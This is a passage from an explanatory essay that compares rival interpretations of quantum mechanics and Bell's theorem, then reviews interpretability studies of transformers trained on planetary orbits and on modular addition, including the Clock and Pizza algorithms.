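The third reason is that measuring devices are also made of particles. If the wave function covers the electron and the device together, the final positions of the device's parts also follow |ψ|², which gives each reading the same odds as in the standard theory. Even a measurement of energy or spin is recorded as the position of something, such as a pointer or a spot of ink, so the two theories agree on every result.

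The rival pictures can agree on results while describing very different events. In the lowest energy state of hydrogen, the phase of the wave function is the same everywhere, so in Bohm's picture the electron stands still. Measuring its momentum still gives the usual range of values, because the measurement changes the wave function and sets the electron moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* mentions velocity formulas besides Bohm's that give different paths but the same statistics, and defends his choice as arguably the simplest.

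### Many worlds and Copenhagen

Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that physicists keep Schrödinger's equation and drop the collapse rule, without adding anything else. In his theory, known as the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function has a branch for each possible result after a measurement. All of the branches are real, and each contains a copy of the experimenter who sees one reading. Bohm's theory has the same branches, but the particles occupy only one of them. Everett's theory has fewer laws, but its critics ask what it means for one result to have a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent if both are certain to occur.

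The Copenhagen interpretation developed from the ideas of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, who did not always agree. It usually holds that a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, so it is meaningless to ask which slit an unobserved electron went through. Physicists describe their instruments in classical terms and use the wave function to calculate what the instruments will show. Some modern versions treat the wave function as a summary of what someone knows, so collapse is no more mysterious than learning the result of a coin toss. Bohm objected that the Copenhagen view forbids physicists even to imagine what might determine an individual result, without proving that this restriction is necessary.

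### Present evidence and all possible evidence

Underdetermination can be temporary or permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. This underdetermination is temporary, because looking in the shopping bag would settle the matter. The number of molecules in a gas was underdetermined in the same way until Perrin's generation found other ways to measure it. Underdetermination is permanent if the rival accounts agree on all the evidence anyone could ever collect.

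Convincing examples of permanent underdetermination are rare, and quantum mechanics is perhaps the best one. *A Closer Look at the Underdetermination Thesis* compares fundamental theories by their consequences for pointer readings and counts Bohm's theory and many-worlds as equivalent by this standard. An ablation can distinguish two neural networks that have the same outputs, but nobody can run a comparable test on these two theories because, as long as quantum equilibrium holds, experimenters cannot set or learn a particle's position more precisely than its wave function allows.

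The equivalence holds only for particles in quantum equilibrium. Particles outside it would violate the Born rule, and the physicist Antony Valentini has suggested looking for some, but nobody has found any. The proof also covers only particles moving much slower than light. Extending Bohm's theory to faster particles is difficult because each particle's velocity can depend on where distant particles are at the same moment, and in special relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

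Experimenters have nevertheless claimed evidence both for and against Bohm's paths. In 2011 a group used very gentle measurements to reconstruct average photon paths behind two slits that looked like Bohm's. In 2025 another group argued that the speed of particles tunnelling through a barrier did not fit his theory. If standard quantum mechanics predicts the readings in these experiments, Bohm's theory predicts them too, so neither result can favour one picture. Physicists still dispute how to infer a path or a speed from the readings.

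### Bell's inequality

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no hidden variables, such as Bohm's positions, could underlie quantum mechanics. Almost all physicists believed him. The physicist John Bell saw that Bohm's theory was a counterexample and looked for what von Neumann had wrongly assumed. He also noticed that in Bohm's theory the setting of one instrument can affect the result at another instrument far away. This happens with entangled particles, which share a wave function that does not divide into one for each particle. In 1964 Bell proved that every hidden-variable theory must have this feature.

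The version that experimenters usually test is the CHSH inequality, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. A source sends one particle of an entangled pair to each of two laboratories. The first laboratory chooses between settings a and a′, the second chooses between b and b′, and each records +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry their answers with them from the source. Call the answers for the four settings A, A′, B and B′. Then

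AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. The total for any pair is therefore +2 or −2, and the average over many pairs must lie between those values. No pair reveals all four answers, but the experimenters can average each product over the pairs for which they chose those settings, as long as their choices are unrelated to the answers the particles carry. Writing E(a,b) for the average product with settings a and b, the prediction is

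|E(a,b) + E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) − E(a′,b′)| ≤ 2.

The limit is still 2 if the answers involve chance instead of being fixed in advance, provided that the odds in each laboratory depend only on its own setting and on what the particles brought from the source.

Quantum mechanics gives a larger number. For two spins in the singlet state, the average product is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two settings. If a is 0°, a′ 90°, b 45° and b′ −45°, the first three combinations have angles of 45° and contribute −0.707 each. The last has an angle of 135° and an average of +0.707, which the formula subtracts. The total is −2.83, or 2√2 in size. The laboratories get the predicted relation between their results (opposite for three combinations, equal for the fourth) in 85 per cent of pairs, while no local arrangement can average more than 75 per cent.

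Einstein had argued since 1935 that the wave function is an incomplete description, and whether to agree had seemed a matter of taste. After 1964, physicists could test the kind of more complete theory he wanted, one without influences at a distance.

Experiments from the 1970s onward mostly agreed with quantum mechanics, but each left a loophole. If the laboratories were too close together, a signal could in principle pass between them in time to coordinate the results. If the detectors missed too many particles, those detected might be an unrepresentative sample. Hensen and colleagues closed both loopholes at once in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015). They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and read out the spins in less than the 4 or so microseconds light takes to travel that distance. Every trial produced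 a result, so missed particles could not bias the sample. They measured 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, in 245 trials. According to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), which reports a second run, two other groups violated a related inequality with photons less than three months later.

These results exclude every theory that meets the conditions of the proof, but none of the three pictures meets them all. Bohm's theory has influences at a distance. Many-worlds rejects the proof's assumption that each measurement has a single result. Copenhagen physicists deny that the particles carry predetermined results. It is also logically possible that something in the past correlates the particles with the experimenters' choices of settings, though few physicists believe this.

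There is still disagreement about what the Copenhagen view gains by denying that particles have properties before anyone measures them. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) gives the common summary that quantum physics cannot be both local and realist, where realist means that particles do have such properties. On this reading, a physicist could give up those properties and keep locality. Bell disagreed. When the two settings are parallel, one result lets an experimenter predict the other with certainty, and he argued that without influences at a distance this is possible only if both results were fixed beforehand. On his argument, locality implies fixed results, so denying them does not save locality. The argument does not apply to many-worlds, because both possible results of each measurement occur.

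### Collapse models

Other physicists avoid the measurement problem by changing Schrödinger's equation so that wave functions collapse spontaneously. In the model that GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in the 1980s, a single particle collapses to a small region about once in 300 million years. A pointer contains so many particles that one of them collapses almost immediately. Because the particles' positions are linked, the whole pointer then ends up in one place. These models are rival theories as well as rival pictures, because their predictions differ slightly from those of standard quantum mechanics.

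One difference is that random collapses jostle charged particles, which should then give off faint X-rays and gamma rays. In 2021 physicists looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, to test the Diósi–Penrose model, which attributes collapse to gravity. The model spreads the mass of each nucleus over a length, R₀, and a smaller R₀ means more radiation. The natural choice for R₀ is the distance over which a germanium nucleus itself is spread, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. The experiment found that R₀ must exceed 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times that distance.

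*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) concludes that this excluded the model with the natural value but not gravity-related collapse in general. Theorists can choose a larger R₀ or a different kind of random noise. Later searches have narrowed these options. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) used a xenon-filled dark matter detector to improve the limits on the Diósi–Penrose model by a factor of five and those on another leading model by a factor of a hundred. A collapse model with adjustable constants can survive many such results, but each one reduces the range of values those constants can take.

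### What physicists believe and why

For the theory's centenary in 2025, *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask which interpretation they thought best. It received 1,101 answers, so people interested in the subject are probably overrepresented.

| Preferred account | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Wave function as information or knowledge | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
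| Bohm's theory | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | 4% |

The remaining respondents gave less common answers, including 2 per cent who saw no need for an interpretation. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct. Some 47 per cent called the wave function a mathematical tool, 36 per cent a partial or complete representation of reality, and 8 per cent a description of subjective beliefs. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025), a reprint of Gibney's article, reports that 31 per cent said an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 14 per cent said it does not, and 48 per cent called the question "meaningless". CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found a range of views at every career stage, so age does not explain the split.

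Experiments can't explain these preferences, so respondents gave other reasons. The philosopher Décio Krause chose Copenhagen as the simplest account available, and the physicist Časlav Brukner attributed its popularity to its usefulness in everyday work. Nearly half of the experimentalists chose Copenhagen, compared with 33 per cent of theorists and 20 per cent of those who had researched the theory's foundations. Many-worlds can also be considered simple because of its equations, although it involves many universes. Relativity counts against Bohm's theory and the collapse models, and some physicists like the information view because it needs no influence travelling faster than light. Renato Renner, who works on quantum foundations, suspected that many of his colleagues calculate without thinking much about what the theory means. Even so, 86 per cent of respondents thought attempts at interpretation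 were valuable.

### Judging a picture by the research it leads to

Bohm expected his picture to lead to new predictions eventually. He compared hidden variables to atoms at a time when chemists could still describe everything in terms of pressure, volume and mass. He thought quantum theory would fail at distances of about 10⁻¹³ centimetres, roughly the size of a proton, and his framework allowed changes to the equations at that scale that the usual interpretation could not describe. Quantum theory still works at the far smaller distances that particle accelerators have since probed.

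Bohm's picture helped Bell find his theorem, a use Bohm had not planned. The proof needs only short calculations that physicists could have done in the 1920s, but nobody published it until Bell had studied Bohm's theory and asked whether its influences at a distance could be avoided. Bell had also studied Einstein's 1935 argument, so someone else might have reached the theorem without Bohm. Once Bell had the proof, nobody needed Bohm's particles to understand or test it, just as Maxwell's readers did not need his vortices. The theorem is evidence that the picture was worth having, whether or not electrons have paths.

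The same distinction applies to a recent claim for many-worlds. In 2024 Hartmut Neven of Google said that the speed of the company's Willow quantum chip supported the idea that quantum computers calculate in parallel universes. All three pictures predict the same output from the chip, so its success is not evidence for one over the others. Whether thinking about parallel universes helped anyone invent a quantum computer or an algorithm for one is a separate, historical question, which notebooks, letters and published papers can help answer.

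## Planetary orbits: fitted curves, one force law and a transformer that predicts planets

Astronomers in the early seventeenth century had accurate rules for the motions of the planets, but no law from which to derive them until Isaac Newton supplied one in 1687. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained transformers on simulated orbits to see whether a network that predicts planets well contains anything like Newton's law. Their results conflict, partly because they used different tests.

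### From Kepler's rules to Newton's equation

Johannes Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's observations, the most accurate of their time. He rejected an early scheme built on circles because it missed Brahe's positions for Mars by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width. In 1609 and 1619 he published three laws that fitted the observations. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

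In Newton's theory, a star of mass M pulls a planet of mass m at distance r with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant. For a circular orbit, Kepler's third law follows in a few lines. A planet moving in a circle at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/r, and force equals mass times acceleration, so

GMm/r² = mv²/r.

The planet covers the circumference 2πr in one period T, so v = 2πr/T. Substituting this gives

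T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

The planet's mass cancels, so the factor in brackets is the same for every planet. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³) = √140.6, or about 11.9 Earth years, which matches the observed value.

Kepler's rule gives that figure too, but Newton's equation also connects the planets with falling objects. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. If the same force pulls both and weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/3,600 = 0.0027 metres per second squared. Its actual acceleration, calculated only from its orbital radius r (384,000 kilometres) and period T (27.3 days) as 4π²r/T², is also 0.0027.

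Under the equation, Kepler's rules are only approximate. Callisto, one of Jupiter's moons, orbits at 1.88 million kilometres every 16.7 days, from which we can calculate that Jupiter's mass is about 1/1,050 of the Sun's. Jupiter therefore moves the Sun slightly, and the exact formula for its period uses the combined mass of the Sun and Jupiter, M + m, instead of the Sun's mass M alone. This makes Jupiter's year about two days shorter than Kepler's rule implies. Duhem concluded from such discrepancies that Newton could not simply have generalised from Kepler's laws, since Newton's theory contradicts them.

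MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) lists cannonballs, tides and flights to the Moon among the phenomena that Newton's laws cover and Kepler's do not. Planets also pull on one another, so none follows an exact ellipse. Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. The same method failed for Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Albert Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a theory in which gravity is not a force.

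### Unification and causes

In 1713 Newton wrote that he had been unable to discover the cause of gravity and would not invent one. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz objected to a pull across empty space with no mechanism behind it. Philosophers who think Newton nevertheless explained the orbits often appeal to unification.

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Kepler's laws, Galileo's law of falling bodies and the tides were separate facts until Newton showed that they all followed from the laws of motion and gravitation. Independent facts are hard to count, though, because anyone can join Kepler's laws to Galileo's with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman tried to prevent this by counting only laws that do not split into parts for which we could have separate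 evidence. Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that physicists usually explain things by combining several laws of this kind, and Friedman's definition did not allow for that.

Kitcher later counted patterns of argument instead. Newton's pattern is to list the bodies and their masses, write down the gravitational force on each, set force equal to mass times acceleration, and solve for the path. An astronomer can use the same pattern for Jupiter, the Moon or a comet. Kitcher thought the best explanations derive the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. Strictness matters because a loose pattern, such as "God wanted it, so it happened", would yield any conclusion.

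Critics reply that unifying facts is not the same as giving their causes. An astronomer can use Newton's template to calculate Mars's position in 1600 from its position today. This calculation unifies the facts as well as a prediction does, but today's position does not explain the position in 1600. Kitcher hoped the order of causes would follow from the best unification, while his critics think we must already know the causes to tell which derivations explain anything.

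Newton's equation covered an enormous range of facts without giving a mechanism, whereas a circuit explanation describes a mechanism, but often for only one behaviour of one network.

The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, applies the idea of unification to what networks learn. He credits a network with understanding if its internal model tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. He thinks deep networks often meet this standard. However, he considers their understanding "only weakly unifying", spread over many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles.

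### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would get from Kepler's laws to Newton's. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. They left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated the positions with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Every orbit was therefore an exact ellipse, without irregularities like those that led to the discovery of Neptune. Newton's law could still simplify the data, because the stars had different masses and the law relates a star's mass to the size and period of each orbit.

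The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned to predict a planet's next position. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as tokens. On solar systems outside the training data, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

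Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out what such a network has learned. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. In the probe, researchers give copies of the trained network small new tasks and examine how the copies generalise.

The same paper applies the probe to a simpler example. A walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first, and the network sees only the moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. The experimenters randomly label each position 0 or 1, then fine-tune the network (train it further) on a few labelled sequences. If it has learned to track the position, it should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The probe repeats this with many random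 labellings and scores both properties, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative. A transformer whose predicted moves were always legal scored only 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second.

The state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, from which Newton's laws determine all later motion. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples whose labels depended on the state in a simple way. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

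They next fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true forces at 1 per cent of the points. They rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest had length 1, which removed the masses from the problem. The transformer's predictions were still poor.

In a larger test they used thousands of two-body systems and ran a symbolic regression on the predicted strength of the force. This is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including

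F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. The same search returned Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from an oracle that had the true state.

The masses complicate this larger test because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which cancels out of its orbit and is therefore almost impossible to infer from its positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled forces from every test orbit in the training data. Within an orbit the masses are fixed, so only the distance varied. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which visibly move each other, and again got a nonsensical formula.

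Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The evidence for separate laws is weaker than the evidence that Newton's law is missing from the predictions. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a search for short formulas can return a different one each time if no short formula fits well. The oracle's success shows that the search works on good predictions, but not that the five poorly fitting formulas are separate laws.

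### Missing from the network or erased by the test

Fine-tuning changes the network being studied. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and argue that the fine-tuning had destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They left the network unchanged and looked for the force with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations with weights chosen to match a given quantity.

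On solar systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe applied directly to the input coordinates reached only 0.45, so much of the higher correlation depended on computation in the network's layers. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true values. A symbolic regression on the first probe's output gave an inverse-square term plus an extra term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. This only approximates Newton's law, in which the masses multiply the inverse square.

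Internò and colleagues also found that the layers fine-tuning changed most became worse at representing speed and distance, but not mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That plausibly explains the poor force predictions for our solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't explain the nonsensical formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied masses.

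Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict a simulated supernova, but the networks predicted it badly. A linear probe for the gas's energy was off by 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, apparently because the network learned the new task during the test.

A linear probe tests whether information about the force is easy to extract from the network, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on Newton's state when it learns something new from a few examples. Both results could be correct, because a network could represent the force fairly well and still generalise from other features.

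### Ellipses and forces inside the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the original network represents position. Each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random list of numbers, so bins 3,500 and 3,501 are at first no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Linear probes on the trained network's representations of the bins recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without reliable distances cannot compute an inverse-square force.

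That explanation is incomplete, because the same network predicts positions almost perfectly and so must use the coordinates better than this linear reading suggests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form.

In experiments on a simple oscillation, more data improved the map and more bins made it worse. The researchers' fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. They therefore removed the bins and gave the network plain numbers as coordinates, a method that Vafa and colleagues had tried and found inferior. At first, small errors fed into later predictions and grew, and the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors. With the best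 settings for each method, plain coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data tested.

The last change was to the context length, which is how many past positions the network receives. Newton's law suggests that two should be enough. For a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and puts it at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

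Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on simulated orbits around a single fixed star. They then used linear probes to look for the strength of the force and its two components, and for quantities that describe the ellipse, including its length, width and orientation. The table gives approximate R² values for the layer where each probe worked best.

| Positions in the context | Force | Ellipse |
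|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The short-context network represented the force almost exactly, and the long-context network did the same for the ellipse. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. (One appendix caption reverses the relationship, but the main text and the appendix's discussion agree with the table.) The long-context network also predicted more accurately over long stretches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse, which is fitted to many positions and so is less sensitive to an error in any one.

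Each network received enough information to calculate the other's quantities, since two positions and a known star determine the whole ellipse, and a network that receives 100 positions also receives the last two. But the networks differed only in degree, because each also represented the other's quantities with an R² of about 0.9. The star never changed, so the force was a fixed function of the planet's position, and the networks did not have to work out how force depends on mass, which was part of the problem in the 2025 study.

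A probe also cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. *Compact but Moving* (2026), which studies a different kind of network that predicts the motion of two objects, distinguishes information that researchers can decode from structure they can change to alter the predictions. It describes an earlier experiment in which researchers changed a network's internal state once, in four dimensions, to give an object a new velocity. The network's next 12 predictions followed the new course. Liu and colleagues report no such intervention for force or the ellipse, so their evidence that the networks compute with these quantities is indirect.

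### Whether anyone needed to look inside

Networks that predicted orbits accurately did not all represent the same quantities. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the 2026 paper, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique" and that many can do equally well on a single task. People can catch a ball, for example, without solving Newton's equations. The abstract of the paper's conference version, *From Kepler to Newton*, still treats the Newtonian model as the "veridical" one. The orbit predictions don't support that preference, since the network that represented ellipses predicted better. The evidence for Newton's law comes from the tides, Neptune and falling apples, none of which was in the training data.

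*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) states that even an endless, noiseless recording of a motion may not identify the law behind it. It compares an inverse-square attraction with a force that grows in proportion to distance, as in a spring. With suitable constants, both keep a planet on a circle of radius 1 with a period of 6.3 time units. A circular orbit of radius 2 distinguishes them, because it takes 17.8 units under the inverse-square force but still 6.3 under the spring-like one. Kepler's third law is evidence of the same kind, because a spring-like pull from the Sun would make every planet's year equally long.

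Vafa and colleagues applied this strategy to a network by giving it new tasks instead of new starting points. They showed that it did not generalise the way Newton's laws would, without needing to identify any internal variable. In their tests on the board game Othello, the probe scores also correlated with how well networks learned new tasks that depended on the board, so the scores had some practical use.

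The experimenter must propose a world model before running the test, and a failed test does not show what the network has learned instead. The researchers had a partial answer for Othello. When networks reconstructed the board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one, which was all the networks needed to predict moves. For the planets, the researchers could only suggest in general terms that the network had learned piecemeal rules.

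Liu and colleagues filled that gap with a specific alternative, the ellipse, which they found by looking inside networks they had trained. They could probe for ellipses and forces because Kepler and Newton had already described both, but those probes would miss a third method that nobody had thought of.

A behavioural test might also have distinguished the two kinds of network. If a collision changed a planet's velocity halfway through the recorded positions, a network that fits one ellipse to the whole record should predict poorly, while a network that works from the last two positions should soon recover. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test. Recovery would not be evidence that the short-context network represents force, because within two steps it no longer receives any position from before the collision.

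Inspecting the network was more useful for deciding what to change. Its poor map of positions was a reason to remove the bins, and doing so, together with adding noise, improved the predictions. The idea of shortening the context came from Newton's equation, not from inspecting the network. Liu and colleagues also changed the data, replacing many stars and planets with one of each, so their experiments do not show how much each change contributed to the clearer force representation.

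Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, stayed closer to the original design, with a transformer of about the same size and 7,000 bins per coordinate. They fine-tuned it on 25 labelled forces per orbit and scored how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones (1 is perfect, 0 is the average for random directions). The plain network scored 0.337. A version that used positions relative to the star and was also trained on how its internal activity should change as a planet moves scored 0.544. Each figure comes from a single training run.

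The low scores are surprising because finding the force's direction doesn't require a law of gravity. The force points from the planet to the star, and the input contains both positions. A network that gets the direction wrong is making a geometric error, at least when trained on so few labels. This supports the concern about how the original network represented position, and it suggests that a poor force prediction is weak evidence about whether a network has learned gravitation.

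Christou and colleagues also found that a model's forecasts can become more accurate while its behaviour becomes less physical, and vice versa. Angular momentum should stay constant along an orbit, which is the modern form of Kepler's law of equal areas. In one comparison, the extra training made predicted positions more accurate but increased the drift in angular momentum. With a different network design, it reduced the drift but made the positions less accurate.

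So far the account of these networks' internals has been useful for diagnosing them, but nobody has needed it to predict their outputs or to show that they generalise badly. It is also less general than Newton's equation. Liu and colleagues measured, rather than derived, how the internal variables change with context length. A theory of training that predicted this change would come closer to what Newton did for Kepler's laws.

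## Modular addition: a network whose algorithm can be written down

Modular addition is a much simpler task than predicting how planets move, and researchers know far more about how small networks do it. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

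### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs for training and the rest for testing. They concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

With a modulus of 5, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2.

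The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it needs a way to get from the coordinates of two angles to the coordinates of their sum. Two trigonometric identities do this:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 3 and 4, the first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. The network then gives every possible answer c a score,

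score(c) = cos(2π(3 + 4 − c)/5),

and outputs the answer with the highest score. The score is 1 for c = 2, about 0.31 for 1 and 3, and about −0.81 for 0 and 4.

The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency, because with a modulus of 113 the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 on a single circle, and a tiny error could put one of them first. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and added the scores. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5. An answer 1 too large scores 0.71 on the first circle but −0.97 on the last, and totals −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 away from the right one, total 2.6.

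### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the network's initial representation of the numbers, and later layers made significant use of five. Most neurons (433 of 512) closely followed a simple formula built from waves of a single frequency. A sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, of which there are about 1.44 million, one for each pair and each possible answer.

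The ablations are stronger evidence that the network uses these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's loss, a measure of its error, much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The theory also picks out ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only those directions, the loss halved. When they removed only those directions, it rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

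The simplified network's better performance is good evidence that the real network uses the circles to compute its answers. It also means the description differs slightly from the real network, which contains some leftover activity that makes it less accurate.

### What changed before test accuracy did

These networks learn in an odd way called *grokking*. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

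Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look for changes earlier in training. They measured the network's error when only those frequencies remained in its scores ("restricted loss") and its error on the training examples when those frequencies were removed ("excluded loss"). For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised, and removing the frequencies made little difference. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to depend on the circles even for examples it had already memorised. Test performance stayed flat during this period and improved only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

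The circuit therefore explained something that the accuracy curve did not show. However, someone with access to all the network's output scores could calculate both measures without examining any neurons, because the measures use only those scores. The five frequencies also stand out in a Fourier transform of the scores. Studying the internals gave researchers a reason to analyse the outputs this way, and evidence that the network computes with these frequencies.

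The measures were also retrospective, because the researchers took the frequencies from the finished network. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come, but found that it depended on weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Weight decay favours the circles because they need smaller weights than memorisation does. Theories of learning would have to explain why training produces waves.

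### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the Clock and reported that some networks use a different one. For addition modulo 59, it compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, which ordinary attention can perform. A network with fixed attention can only add the two positions together before passing them to its neurons.

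In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the two inputs. For 3 and 4 with a modulus of 5, this midpoint is at 252°. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which have the same sum, is at 72°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The midpoint of every pair whose answer is 2 lies on that line. Each of the other answers has its own line, and together the lines divide the disc into slices.

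Doubling either angle gives 144°, the position of 2. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting scores are

score(c) = |cos(π(a − b)/5)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/5).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. For 3 and 4 the distance is 0.81, so the right answer scores 0.81 and the next best 0.25. For 0 and 2 the distance is 0.31, so the right answer has a smaller lead, with 0.31 against 0.10. If two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle, every score is close to zero and the network can easily make a mistake. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The fixed-attention network got 33 per cent of sums right with its best-represented circle alone and 91 per cent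 with three.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. They also defined *distance irrelevance*, which is low when the right answer's score depends heavily on how far apart the inputs are. The measure was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. Networks with intermediate amounts of attention changed from one type to the other, and some may have used both algorithms at once.

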